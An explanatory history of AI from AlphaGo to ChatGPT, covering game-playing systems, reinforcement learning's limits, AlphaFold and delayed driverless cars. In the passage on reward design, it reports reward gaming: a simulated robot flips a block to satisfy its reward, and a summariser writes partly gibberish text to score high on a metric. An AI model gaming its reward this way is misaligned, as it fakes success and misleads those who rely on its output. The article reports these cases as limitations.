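# The apparent slowdown in AI between AlphaGo and ChatGPT, and what ended it

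## The years between AlphaGo and ChatGPT

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, at the board game Go. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that produces text on request, and artificial intelligence (AI) became an everyday topic. For most of the time in between, people outside the field saw few advances on that scale. Several promised products, including driverless cars, arrived late or failed, and some commentators expected a slump like those of the 1970s and late 1980s. But the main techniques behind the products of 2022 date from these years.

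### The match in Seoul

Lee and AlphaGo played five games between 9 and 15 March 2016 for a $1 million prize. Lee had predicted he would win by a landslide, but he lost the match by losing the first three games. In the fourth, he found a move that commentators called brilliant, AlphaGo answered with a mistake, and Lee won. The fifth game stayed close for 280 moves before he resigned, making the final score 4–1. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, kept a public diary of the week, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016). In the last entry, he called the result a milestone that had come "a decade earlier than many predicted".

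People followed the match much as they follow a sporting final. A photograph with the Associated Press report by Youkyung Lee (2016), *Go-playing program AlphaGo defeats human champion 4:1*, shows the last game live on television screens in a Seoul electronics store. Fortune (2016), an American business magazine, reported Lee Sedol's overtime and AlphaGo's early blunder in that game. DeepMind puts the total audience at more than 200 million, in the anniversary essay *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026). The essay gives no source for the figure, so it can only be treated as the company's own estimate, but even a fraction of it would be an unusually large audience for a computer science result. When Lee Sedol retired in 2019, he said the reason was that AI was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

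Much of the surprise came from the belief that a win of this kind was ten years away. That estimate was in circulation before Lee played. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015, and *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described that win as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Fan was a much weaker player than Lee, but after the match in Seoul people applied the same ten-year estimate to the win over Lee.

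In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published the day before the match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2016) examined the belief that computers were still a decade away from mastering Go. He knew of no rigorous attempt to ask experts when it would happen. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best earlier Go programs, had predicted a decade. But Michael Bowling, whose own program had essentially solved a form of poker, had told Brundage a year earlier that it would take five years at most. And in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by one year. Some well-informed people were surprised in 2016, but those who had plotted the trend had less reason to be. This gap between impressions and measurements recurs throughout the period.

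### Basic terms

Older AI programs mostly ran on knowledge and rules that people had written into them. Between 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and 2016, programs that learn from data, most of them neural networks, took over. This approach had begun as early as the 1960s but had long failed to catch on, according to the Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2*.

A **neural network** consists of many simple units in layers, loosely modelled on the brain's neurons and joined by connections of varying strength. The **parameters** are the numbers that set those strengths, and a large network has billions of them. **Training** is the process of finding useful values for them. To train a network to recognise cats, for example, a computer feeds it a photograph, compares its output with the correct answer, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would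 have reduced the error, and moves on to the next photograph. After millions of rounds, the network can classify pictures that were not in its training data.

The cat example is **supervised learning**, or training on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. In **reinforcement learning**, the program has no labelled answers but tries actions, and those that lead to reward, such as winning a game, become more likely. AlphaGo's developers used supervised learning on the games of human experts, then reinforcement learning on games that the program played against itself. A **generative model** produces new text, images or other data resembling what it was trained on. Most generative models for text are **language models**, which learn to predict text, usually the next word or word fragment.

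**Compute** can mean the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, measured in **FLOP**, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term more broadly in its glossary, as the hardware, software and infrastructure that AI requires, but the narrower sense is more useful for comparing models over time. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the report. A person doing one operation per second would need about three billion billion years to do that many.

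A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. A **plateau** is a period when scores stop rising or rise much more slowly. The term means little without a specific measure, because one score can stall while another rises. An **AI winter** is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI, though the technology may keep improving during it. The term dates from 1984, when leading researchers warned at a conference that inflated expectations could set off a chain reaction of pessimism and funding cuts, similar to a nuclear winter.

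### A timeline from March 2016 to March 2023

Visible progress means advances that people outside the field notice, through news events or products they can use. The table marks which events were visible in this sense. These are judgement calls, and a few are borderline. The public encountered deepfakes as a scandal, and AlphaFold made headlines although only scientists had a use for it.

| Date | Event | Who mainly noticed |
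|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | General public |
| September 2016 | DeepMind presents WaveNet, a network that generates natural-sounding speech | Researchers |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, 3–0 | General public |
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the Transformer, the network design behind later language models | Researchers |
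| Late 2017 | An anonymous Reddit user posts "deepfakes", realistic videos with swapped faces | General public |
| December 2017 | DeepMind's AlphaZero masters Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone | Researchers and players |
| June 2018 | OpenAI releases GPT-1, a language model on the Transformer design | Researchers |
| May 2020 | OpenAI describes GPT-3, a much larger successor | Researchers |
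| November 2020 | DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins with close to laboratory accuracy | Researchers, with wide press coverage |
| January 2021 | OpenAI shows DALL-E, which draws pictures from written descriptions | Researchers |
| April to August 2022 | DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion bring image generation to ordinary users | General public |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | General public |
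| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT | General public |

No entry from the beginning of 2018 to the spring of 2022 records something new that the general public could use. This gap of more than four years largely explains why the period felt slow to people who were not reading research papers. The researchers' entries from the same years include GPT-1, GPT-3 and the first DALL-E, each a direct ancestor of something millions of people were using by the end of 2022. Turner's *10 AI milestones of the last 10 years*, a retrospective for the Royal Institution in London, covers many of the same events and concludes that the breakthroughs were less sudden than they seemed in the news.

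A timeline of successes is biased, however, because it leaves out the products that never came and the research that led nowhere. A period can look busy simply because later events made its papers famous. In 2018 nobody could tell from the GPT-1 paper that the model would matter more than dozens of others.

### Four meanings of "slow progress"

People who say that AI made slow progress after 2016 may be talking about public attention, working products, measured ability, or inputs such as compute and money. These can move in different directions in the same year, so we have to check each episode of the period, from driverless cars to chat assistants, against all four to tell what slowed down.

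Public attention to AI, as seen in audiences, news coverage and conversation, tends to jump when a program passes the best human, while few people notice the earlier progress. In Go, for example, the first program dates from 1968. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, programs were probably better than human beginners by about 1987 and were superhuman by May 2017, though the evidence for the earlier date is thin and partly guesswork. For most of those thirty years, hardly anyone except programmers and Go enthusiasts was watching. Shortly before AlphaGo, a program by Facebook researchers gained two to three amateur ranks within a few months, as Brundage recounts, but few people outside computer Go heard of it.

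**Working products** are things that people or companies can rely on. By this measure the match in Seoul was not progress, since AlphaGo was not for sale, though one of the professional commentators was already looking forward to having it as a study tool at home. Products are hard to forecast because they depend on cost and safety as well as ability, and a system that performs well in a demonstration may need years more work before anyone can rely on it. In the same essay of March 2016, Brundage asked whether it should surprise anyone if Google soon announced a personal assistant with a strong command of language, and found the question difficult to answer. The assistant that caught the public's attention, OpenAI's ChatGPT, came almost seven years later.

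**Measured ability** means results on a stated test, such as a benchmark score or a playing strength. Go and chess players express strength as an Elo rating, in which a 200-point lead means an expected win in about three games out of four. Such numbers allow comparisons across years that impressions do not, but they can mislead over short periods. In the years just before AlphaGo, the best rank achieved by any program on a popular Go server was rising more slowly than before, and someone who looked only at that series in 2014 could reasonably have concluded that progress had reached a plateau. The pace of progress also varies enormously between tasks. Programs took about three decades to go from beginner to superhuman level at Go. Brundage found that on a standard set of Atari video games, programs were near human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, and by early 2016 their average score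 was roughly six times the human one. A score also measures performance only on its own test, so high Atari scores were no evidence that a computer could drive a car.

The **inputs** to AI development are compute, money, data and skilled people. The compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast companies should develop AI. If that rate held evenly, compute grew roughly ten-thousandfold in the 80 months between the match in Seoul and the release of ChatGPT.

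More compute can make an AI system stronger without any new ideas. DeepMind tested AlphaGo on machines of different sizes, and Brundage pointed out how much of its strength came from the hardware. The smallest version ran on 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, the type best suited to neural networks, and was perhaps only slightly stronger than the leading rival programs. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. Across the range of set-ups, the rating rose from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, which is the difference between a human amateur and a professional. Brundage concluded that one should adjust for hardware, data and effort before deciding how large an advance AlphaGo was. That adjustment matters for judging the researchers' ideas, though it doesn't change how strong an opponent Lee faced.

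Inputs do not always move together either. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) that the AI community grew steadily in the 1970s in spite of its failures. The decade counts as the first AI winter because governments in Britain and the United States cut their funding. But by Haigh's count, membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American society for computer scientists, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Joining an interest group takes little effort, and the figures do not measure how much good research the members produced, but they do show that a field can grow while its best-known laboratories are short of money.

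## Game-playing systems after AlphaGo

Between AlphaGo's match in Seoul and the end of 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI built five well-known systems that needed less human help than AlphaGo or played harder games. Measured ability in games rose quickly during years that many people remember as quiet. Few products used the same methods, mainly because of how AlphaGo learned.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

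Go has simple rules and no hidden information, so in principle a computer could play perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end. In practice there are far too many, roughly 10^360, because a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues made the problem manageable with two neural networks. The policy network picks out plausible moves, and the value network estimates who is winning, so the program can stop searching before the end of the game.

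DeepMind first used supervised learning to train the policy network to predict the human player's move in each of 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, the network predicted the human move 57% of the time, while the best result from other research groups was 44.4%. Small gains in accuracy made a large difference to playing strength.

A network that predicts human moves will also imitate human mistakes. DeepMind therefore made a copy of the network and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Each move scored +1 if the player who made it won the game and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusted the parameters to make the winners' moves more likely and the losers' moves less likely. A bad move by the winner also scored +1, but these scoring errors mostly averaged out over more than a million games.

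To measure the effect of self-play, the researchers tested the new network against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which simulated 100,000 continuations per move. The network won 85% of the games by playing moves according to its own probabilities, without looking ahead. The best previous network trained only on human games had won 11% against Pachi. The AlphaGo paper attributes that 11% to an earlier system, although *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), an essay by Sarah Dean based on her reinforcement learning class at Cornell, attributes it to AlphaGo's own network before self-play. The effect of self-play is clearer in games between AlphaGo's own two networks, where the copy trained by self-play won more than 80% against the original.

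The value network was harder to train. DeepMind first trained it on human games, but neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million games of self-play and took only one position from each. This brought the two errors close together, at 0.226 and 0.234, which means that the network generalised to new positions.

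During a real game, AlphaGo combined the networks through Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs had used since the 2000s. The program grows a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations, each of which goes like this:

1. From the current position, follow the tree downwards, always taking the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability that the policy network gives the move and N is the number of earlier visits.
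2. At a position that is new to the tree, run the policy network once to get P for each possible next move.
3. Estimate who is winning there. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game, played to the end by a much cruder policy that needs two millionths of a second per move.
4. Use this estimate to update Q and N for every move along the path.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. The version that averaged both estimates in step 3 won at least 95% of its games against versions that did not. The search worked better with the original policy network than with the self-play copy, even though the copy was stronger. Silver and colleagues suspected this was because humans consider a wider range of good moves, while self-play training favors a single best one. The copy was still useful because it played the games that trained the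 value network.

The bonus in step 1 lets the program depart from human habits. After 99 visits, a move that started with a probability of 50% has a bonus only half as large as that of an untried move with a probability of 1%. So the search eventually tries unlikely moves, and it returns to them if their Q is high. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised the commentators, almost all of whom said that no human would have played it. DeepMind's engineers looked up the move's probability and found that it was 1 in 10,000. Dean explains that this number came from the network trained on human games, so it estimates how often a strong human would choose the move. Lee thought about his reply for more than 12 minutes and lost the game. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said later. Dean's view is closer to that of a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo a very simple program,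 since it combined existing methods on a very large scale and with careful engineering.

### The successors, 2017 to 2019

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games, starting with random moves and improving only through self-play. Hassabis calls it arguably the strongest player in history. Its design still included some knowledge of Go. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change how good a position is for either side, so the developers could make eight training examples from each position.

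AlphaZero followed in December 2017. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it didn't rotate and reflect board positions to get more training data, because that doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) used the same algorithm and settings for chess, shogi and Go and supplied only the rules. A single network estimated both the move probabilities and who was winning. If the search preferred a move to which the network had given a low probability, training raised that probability, which made the next search better.

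In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Against the leading shogi program, Elmo, it won 90 and lost 8, and at Go it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000, but AlphaZero's network directed its search to the promising positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a work on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong.

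The speed of this learning impressed people at least as much as the scores. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the self-play games. One such chip would have needed more than two years for the same work. The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and each copy could play only that game.

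In board games, unlike most human activities, players take turns and see everything. OpenAI chose Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. A Go game takes about 150 moves, while OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions per game, without tree search. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI scaled up existing reinforcement learning methods, using a network 20 times the size of AlphaGo's and training it for 25 times as long. Wins were too rare to learn from on their own, so OpenAI also rewarded the system for intermediate events such as collecting resources.

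On 13 April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure is a little generous, since the human side abandoned 3,140 of the games it lost. The match also used a restricted version of the game. Players normally choose from 117 characters, but OpenAI Five supported only 17, and programmers had written fixed rules for some tasks, such as the order in which to buy items. The publisher also periodically released new versions of the game, and Berner and colleagues had to develop a way to transfer the old network to each new set-up, because starting again every few weeks would have cost too much.

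DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, another real-time game with hidden information. In October 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the top league, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) presents it as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game. AlphaGo Zero had trained without human games, but DeepMind brought them back for AlphaStar, whose programs first learned from them and then improved by playing against one another in a training league.

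MuZero, introduced in November 2019, could plan without being given the rules of a game. AlphaZero had needed the rules to work out what the board would look like after each move in its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, pointed out that this need for known rules or an accurate simulator had kept such planning methods out of robotics, industrial control and digital assistants. MuZero converts its observations into an internal summary and learns to predict how each action changes it. The summary only has to be good enough to predict rewards, sensible moves and the likely winner, so it doesn't have to reproduce the board or screen. The search then runs on these predictions.

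MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and outscored the previous best system on 42 of 57 Atari video games. Looking ahead helped it less on Atari than in Go, perhaps because its predictions were less accurate on Atari. Although MuZero could plan without a simulator, it still needed one for training. The main version played 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which would take more than ten years at normal speed.

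### Why the methods were slow to leave games

When MuZero appeared in a scientific journal, David Silver of DeepMind told the BBC that "the real world is messy and complicated, and no-one gives us a rulebook" (*DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*). The best-known account of the other difficulties with reinforcement learning is Alex Irpan's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, believed in the method and wanted more people to work on it. But when people asked him whether it could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time.

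His first complaint was that the systems needed too much practice. One of the best systems of 2017 needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to reach human level on the typical Atari game, while most people pick up such a game within minutes. That much practice is easy to get in a simulator, but a robot that needs thousands of attempts wears out, and a car can't learn by crashing. *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, an article in the online magazine The Gradient, attributed the problem to learning every task from scratch. It compared this to someone who has never played a game of any kind, is told only which moves are legal, and has to work out the aim by losing thousands of times.

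Defining the reward is also difficult. In Go it is a win or a loss, but elsewhere someone has to write it down, and programs exploit gaps between the written reward and the intended one. Irpan describes a simulated robot that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it learned to tip the block over, which raised that face. Researchers at the software company Salesforce rewarded a text summariser for scoring high on a standard automatic measure. It did so with summaries that were partly gibberish, and the company used a different model.

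Training was also unreliable. On one of the simplest test problems, balancing a pendulum, three of Irpan's ten runs failed, although the ten differed only in their random starting numbers. Even where reinforcement learning worked, older methods often worked better. Boston Dynamics' published research relied mostly on classical control techniques, though many people assumed its walking robots used reinforcement learning. Irpan looked for cases where companies used deep reinforcement learning in practice and found two, both at Google. One reduced the power consumption of data centres and the other helped design image-recognition networks. He acknowledged that other companies might be keeping their uses secret, but thought this less likely.

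Two years later Chen Tessler replied, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, that researchers had tackled most of these problems. For example, they had methods that needed less practice and methods that learned from people's preferences when nobody could write down a reward. The algorithms did improve, but they were slow to produce working products, and the most prominent product depended on many things going right.

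In February 2022 YouTube was using MuZero to compress videos. A video encoder chooses a number between 0 and 255 for each frame, which sets how much detail to throw away, and the finished file has to stay below a size limit. If the encoder uses too much data on a calm opening, too little remains for the action at the end. The task is therefore a series of choices with delayed consequences, like a game, but it has no winner or loser. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, defined winning by comparing each attempt with the program's earlier ones. They kept a running average of past results for each video and size limit, and a new attempt won if it did better than that average, first on respecting the limit and then on picture quality.

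In tests on 3,062 five-second clips, MuZero made files 6.28% smaller on average than the standard encoder did, at the same quality. Jeremy Kahn (2022) reported in *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* that the saving on YouTube itself was about 4%. That is a large amount of data at YouTube's scale, but viewers had no reason to notice because the picture looked the same. Google DeepMind (2022), writing almost six years after the match in Seoul, called the project a first step in taking MuZero beyond research environments.

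Other applications brought gains of similar size. Dean lists improvements of about 4% in how programs use the memory on a chip, and 5–30% from systems that DeepMind specialised for single problems, including chip layout, matrix multiplication and sorting. A computer can automatically score millions of proposed solutions to each of these problems, which is possible for few tasks in an office or a hospital.

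### AlphaFold 2

The largest scientific result of the period came from predicting the shapes of proteins, a different kind of problem from playing games. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and scientists had tried for about fifty years to predict it from the amino acid sequence alone. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to the accuracy of laboratory methods in an international test on proteins whose shapes the organisers had not yet published.

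DeepMind later released the predicted shapes of about 200 million proteins for free. Hassabis says more than 3 million researchers use the database, and in 2024 he and his colleague John Jumper shared in the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) calls the work the biggest AI breakthrough in science to that point. By August 2026 DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Mary Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, reported that scientists were not alarmed, because AlphaFold had largely done what its makers set out to do and researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work.

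An advance as large as AlphaFold is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI as a whole stood still between 2016 and 2022. It is less clear whether AlphaGo deserves credit for it. Hassabis presents AlphaFold as AlphaGo's successor, saying that AlphaGo's success in finding its way through an immense number of possible games convinced him the technology was ready for science. Dean thinks AlphaFold inherited no ideas from AlphaGo, and she is right about the method. AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already determined, and it did not improve by self-play or search a tree of moves. AlphaGo gave DeepMind confidence, a reputation and probably money. These helped the laboratory, but they are not evidence that game-playing methods led to AlphaFold.

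### Were games a detour?

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, said that for several years everyone was doing reinforcement learning on games. He called this "a misstep", one that OpenAI had shared. He wanted something more like an accountant, which does useful work in the real world, and he couldn't see how games would lead to that.

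Karpathy's own attempt to do better also failed. As part of an OpenAI project called Universe, he worked on a program that was meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. A program that starts by clicking at random almost never completes a task, so it almost never receives the rewards it needs to learn. By early 2018, Irpan had heard that Universe was too difficult and that not much got done. Karpathy thinks the program lacked the knowledge of the world that a network picks up by learning to predict large amounts of text. Developers now build computer-using agents on top of language models, and he thinks the language models had to come first.

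Patel put the opposite case to Karpathy, attributing it to Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Animals learn from their own experience without labels or a library of text, so perhaps AI should too. Karpathy answered that evolution builds abilities into animals, which is why a zebra can run minutes after birth. He described training on internet text as a crude but practical substitute for evolution. AlphaZero is the best evidence for Sutton's side because it started from random play, although it learned in small worlds with exact rules and unlimited practice.

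Reinforcement learning came back once there were language models to apply it to, which is a better answer to Karpathy's objection that skill at games led nowhere than Hassabis's defence of games. OpenAI Five learned with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT to give answers that people rated highly. Since 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. On a mathematics or programming problem, a computer can often check the answer, and the model receives a reward if it is correct. Hassabis told Fast Company, a business magazine, in 2026 that games are "a microcosm of something important in real life", and he points out that they allow endless practice. That explains why researchers like games, but it doesn't answer Karpathy's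 objection.

DeepMind's AlphaProof is the clearest link to the game-playing systems. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search, and Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language that lets a computer check every step, which makes mathematics something like a game with exact rules and a clear win. In 2024, together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini reached gold-medal standard. Hassabis describes its approach as inspired by AlphaGo, a looser claim that he has an obvious interest in making.

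In 2018, Irpan listed this route among several plausible futures. He noted that the first AlphaGo was trained on human examples before reinforcement learning, and suggested that others could also use reinforcement learning as a final step, after a faster method had done most of the training. Reasoning models follow that order, but start with human text instead of human Go games. In this respect they resemble the AlphaGo of 2016 more than AlphaZero, which learned without human examples and seemed at the time to have made them unnecessary.

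Karpathy therefore seems right that capable language models had to come first, but too harsh about the work on games. Much of what researchers learned from games proved useful, but only after 2020, when language models could get some answers right and so receive some rewards. Before that, a laboratory with AlphaZero's algorithm, thousands of chips and a worthwhile office task could still have failed to produce anything it could sell.

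## Driverless cars and medical AI

While DeepMind and OpenAI were training programs to play games, carmakers promised that driverless cars would arrive between 2017 and 2021, and IBM promised that Watson would help doctors treat cancer. The cars came late or not at all, and IBM sold most of its health business in 2022. These failures were public, so they probably contributed more to the impression of a slowdown than any research result did.

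### The promised cars

Ford went first, in August 2016. *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021* (Korosec, 2016) reported that the taxis would have no steering wheel or pedals and would drive themselves within limits, such as one part of a city. Ford did not expect private buyers to own such cars until the late 2020s. Taxis appealed to Ford because its chief executive thought a ride without a driver would be five to ten times cheaper.

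Two months later Elon Musk said that every new Tesla would have the cameras and sensors needed for full self-driving. According to IndustryWeek's *Tesla Hastens Self-Driving Future as New Models Add Hardware* (2016), he also planned a drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" by the end of 2017. In November 2017 General Motors (GM) announced plans to launch a driverless ride service in several big cities in 2019. According to Jenkins (2017), in *GM Wants to Bring an Uber-Like Self-Driving Car Service to Big Cities*, this was two years ahead of Ford, and GM's self-driving division had grown from around 90 employees to about 1,200.

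| Company | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | Driverless taxis in high volume by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company they had funded to build the system, in October 2022 |
| Tesla | Hands-free drive across the United States by the end of 2017 | No such drive took place that year. Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car |
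| GM | Ride service in several big cities in 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, in San Francisco only. GM stopped funding the service in December 2024 |

GM's president, Dan Ammann, had said the cars would be ready in 2019 "if we continue on our current rate of change", according to The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*. Extending the trend in Go had predicted superhuman play to within a year. But in driving, the remaining problems were harder than the ones engineers had already solved.

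### The crash in Tempe and the sales that followed

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Fox Business' *New NTSB report in fatal crash involving self-driving car* describes this as the first US death involving a self-driving vehicle. According to Smart Cities Dive, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not predict her path because it kept switching its label for her between vehicle, pedestrian and "other". It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before hitting her.

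Uber had not designed the system to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. People cross roads like that every day, so the crash is stronger evidence of flaws in Uber's engineering than of the limits of machine learning. Supervision also failed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the safety driver was watching a video, and that less than five months earlier Uber had cut back from two people per car to one. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

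The industry shrank over the next few years. Starsky Robotics, which was developing driverless trucks, closed in March 2020. Amazon bought the start-up Zoox that June, and in December Uber handed its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, along with a $400 million investment. Lyft sold its unit to Toyota for $550 million in April 2021. Argo AI closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These events are weaker evidence of a technical failure than they may seem, because the pandemic had cost Uber and Lyft most of their passengers for a time and they needed to stop spending on long-term projects, while Amazon and Toyota were still willing to buy. But none of the sellers would have given up a service that was about to make money.

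### Rare situations

In *The End of Starsky Robotics* (2020), Starsky's founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote that the cost of each improvement to driving software was rising exponentially, whereas investors had expected its performance to improve exponentially. He blamed supervised learning. A network learns common situations quickly because its training data contains many examples of them. As it improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so engineers find it harder to collect examples of the situations it still handles badly.

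A simplified calculation shows how much driving it takes to learn rare situations. Suppose a network needs 100 examples to learn to handle a situation. A fleet can collect them in 100,000 miles if the situation comes up every 1,000 miles, but it needs 100 million miles if the situation comes up once in a million. Each situation that rare matters little on its own, but there are a great many of them. A car that can't handle 100 situations, each of which occurs once in a million miles, will encounter one of them every 10,000 miles on average.

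Two of Waymo's cars ran into such a situation in December 2023. Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving project and, like Google, is owned by Alphabet. *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, 2024) describes a pickup being towed backwards, at an angle to the tow truck. One Waymo car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and touched it, and shortly afterwards a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. A human driver who had never seen a pickup towed like that would still understand at once that it would follow the tow truck.

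Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* quotes a 2018 interview with Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. He estimated that driverless cars could launch in the early 2020s only if safety drivers intervened over 60% less often each year. The actual reduction was about 20% in some years and below 10% in others. At 20% a year, a 60% reduction takes about four years, and at 5% it takes about eighteen. Critics at the time cited figures like these as signs of a coming AI winter.

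Seltz-Axmacher had just failed to raise money and had staked his company on remote human drivers, so he had reasons to doubt that full autonomy was near. Moore's percentages still support his main point. By this measure, the technology was improving every year, but far too slowly to meet the dates Ford and GM had announced.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Even a perfect car would have been hard to launch on time, because road deaths are rare relative to the distance people drive. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death to show that it was no more dangerous than human drivers.

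Suppose the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers, with a probability F of a death in any given mile. The chance that they drive n miles without one is (1 − F)^n, which shrinks as n grows. To be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as people, the researchers looked for the distance at which this chance falls to 5%:

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − F)

With F = 1.09 / 100,000,000, the numerator is about −3.0 and the denominator about −0.0000000109, so n is about 275 million miles. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A fleet with the same death rate would have about a one in twenty chance of causing none, so a fleet that causes none is either at least as safe as human drivers or unusually lucky.

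A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's fleet, the leader at the time, had driven 1.3 million in six years. The 275 million figure is a minimum that assumes no deaths. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing they were safer would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the hundred cars.

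The engineering paper *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and two companies for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Kalra and Paddock derived the 275 million figure without a bell curve, so the criticism doesn't affect it. They did use the approximation for their larger figures, but those involve dozens of expected deaths, where it is reasonably good.

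Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so comparing injury rates takes much less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" before selling a product, and recommended simulations, other kinds of tests and limited pilot services. Waymo more or less followed this approach. In October 2020 it opened a service without safety drivers to the public, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix, so few people outside Arizona had a chance to try it.

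### Waymo in 2026

Ten years after the first promises, driverless taxis are ordinary in a few American cities. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation.

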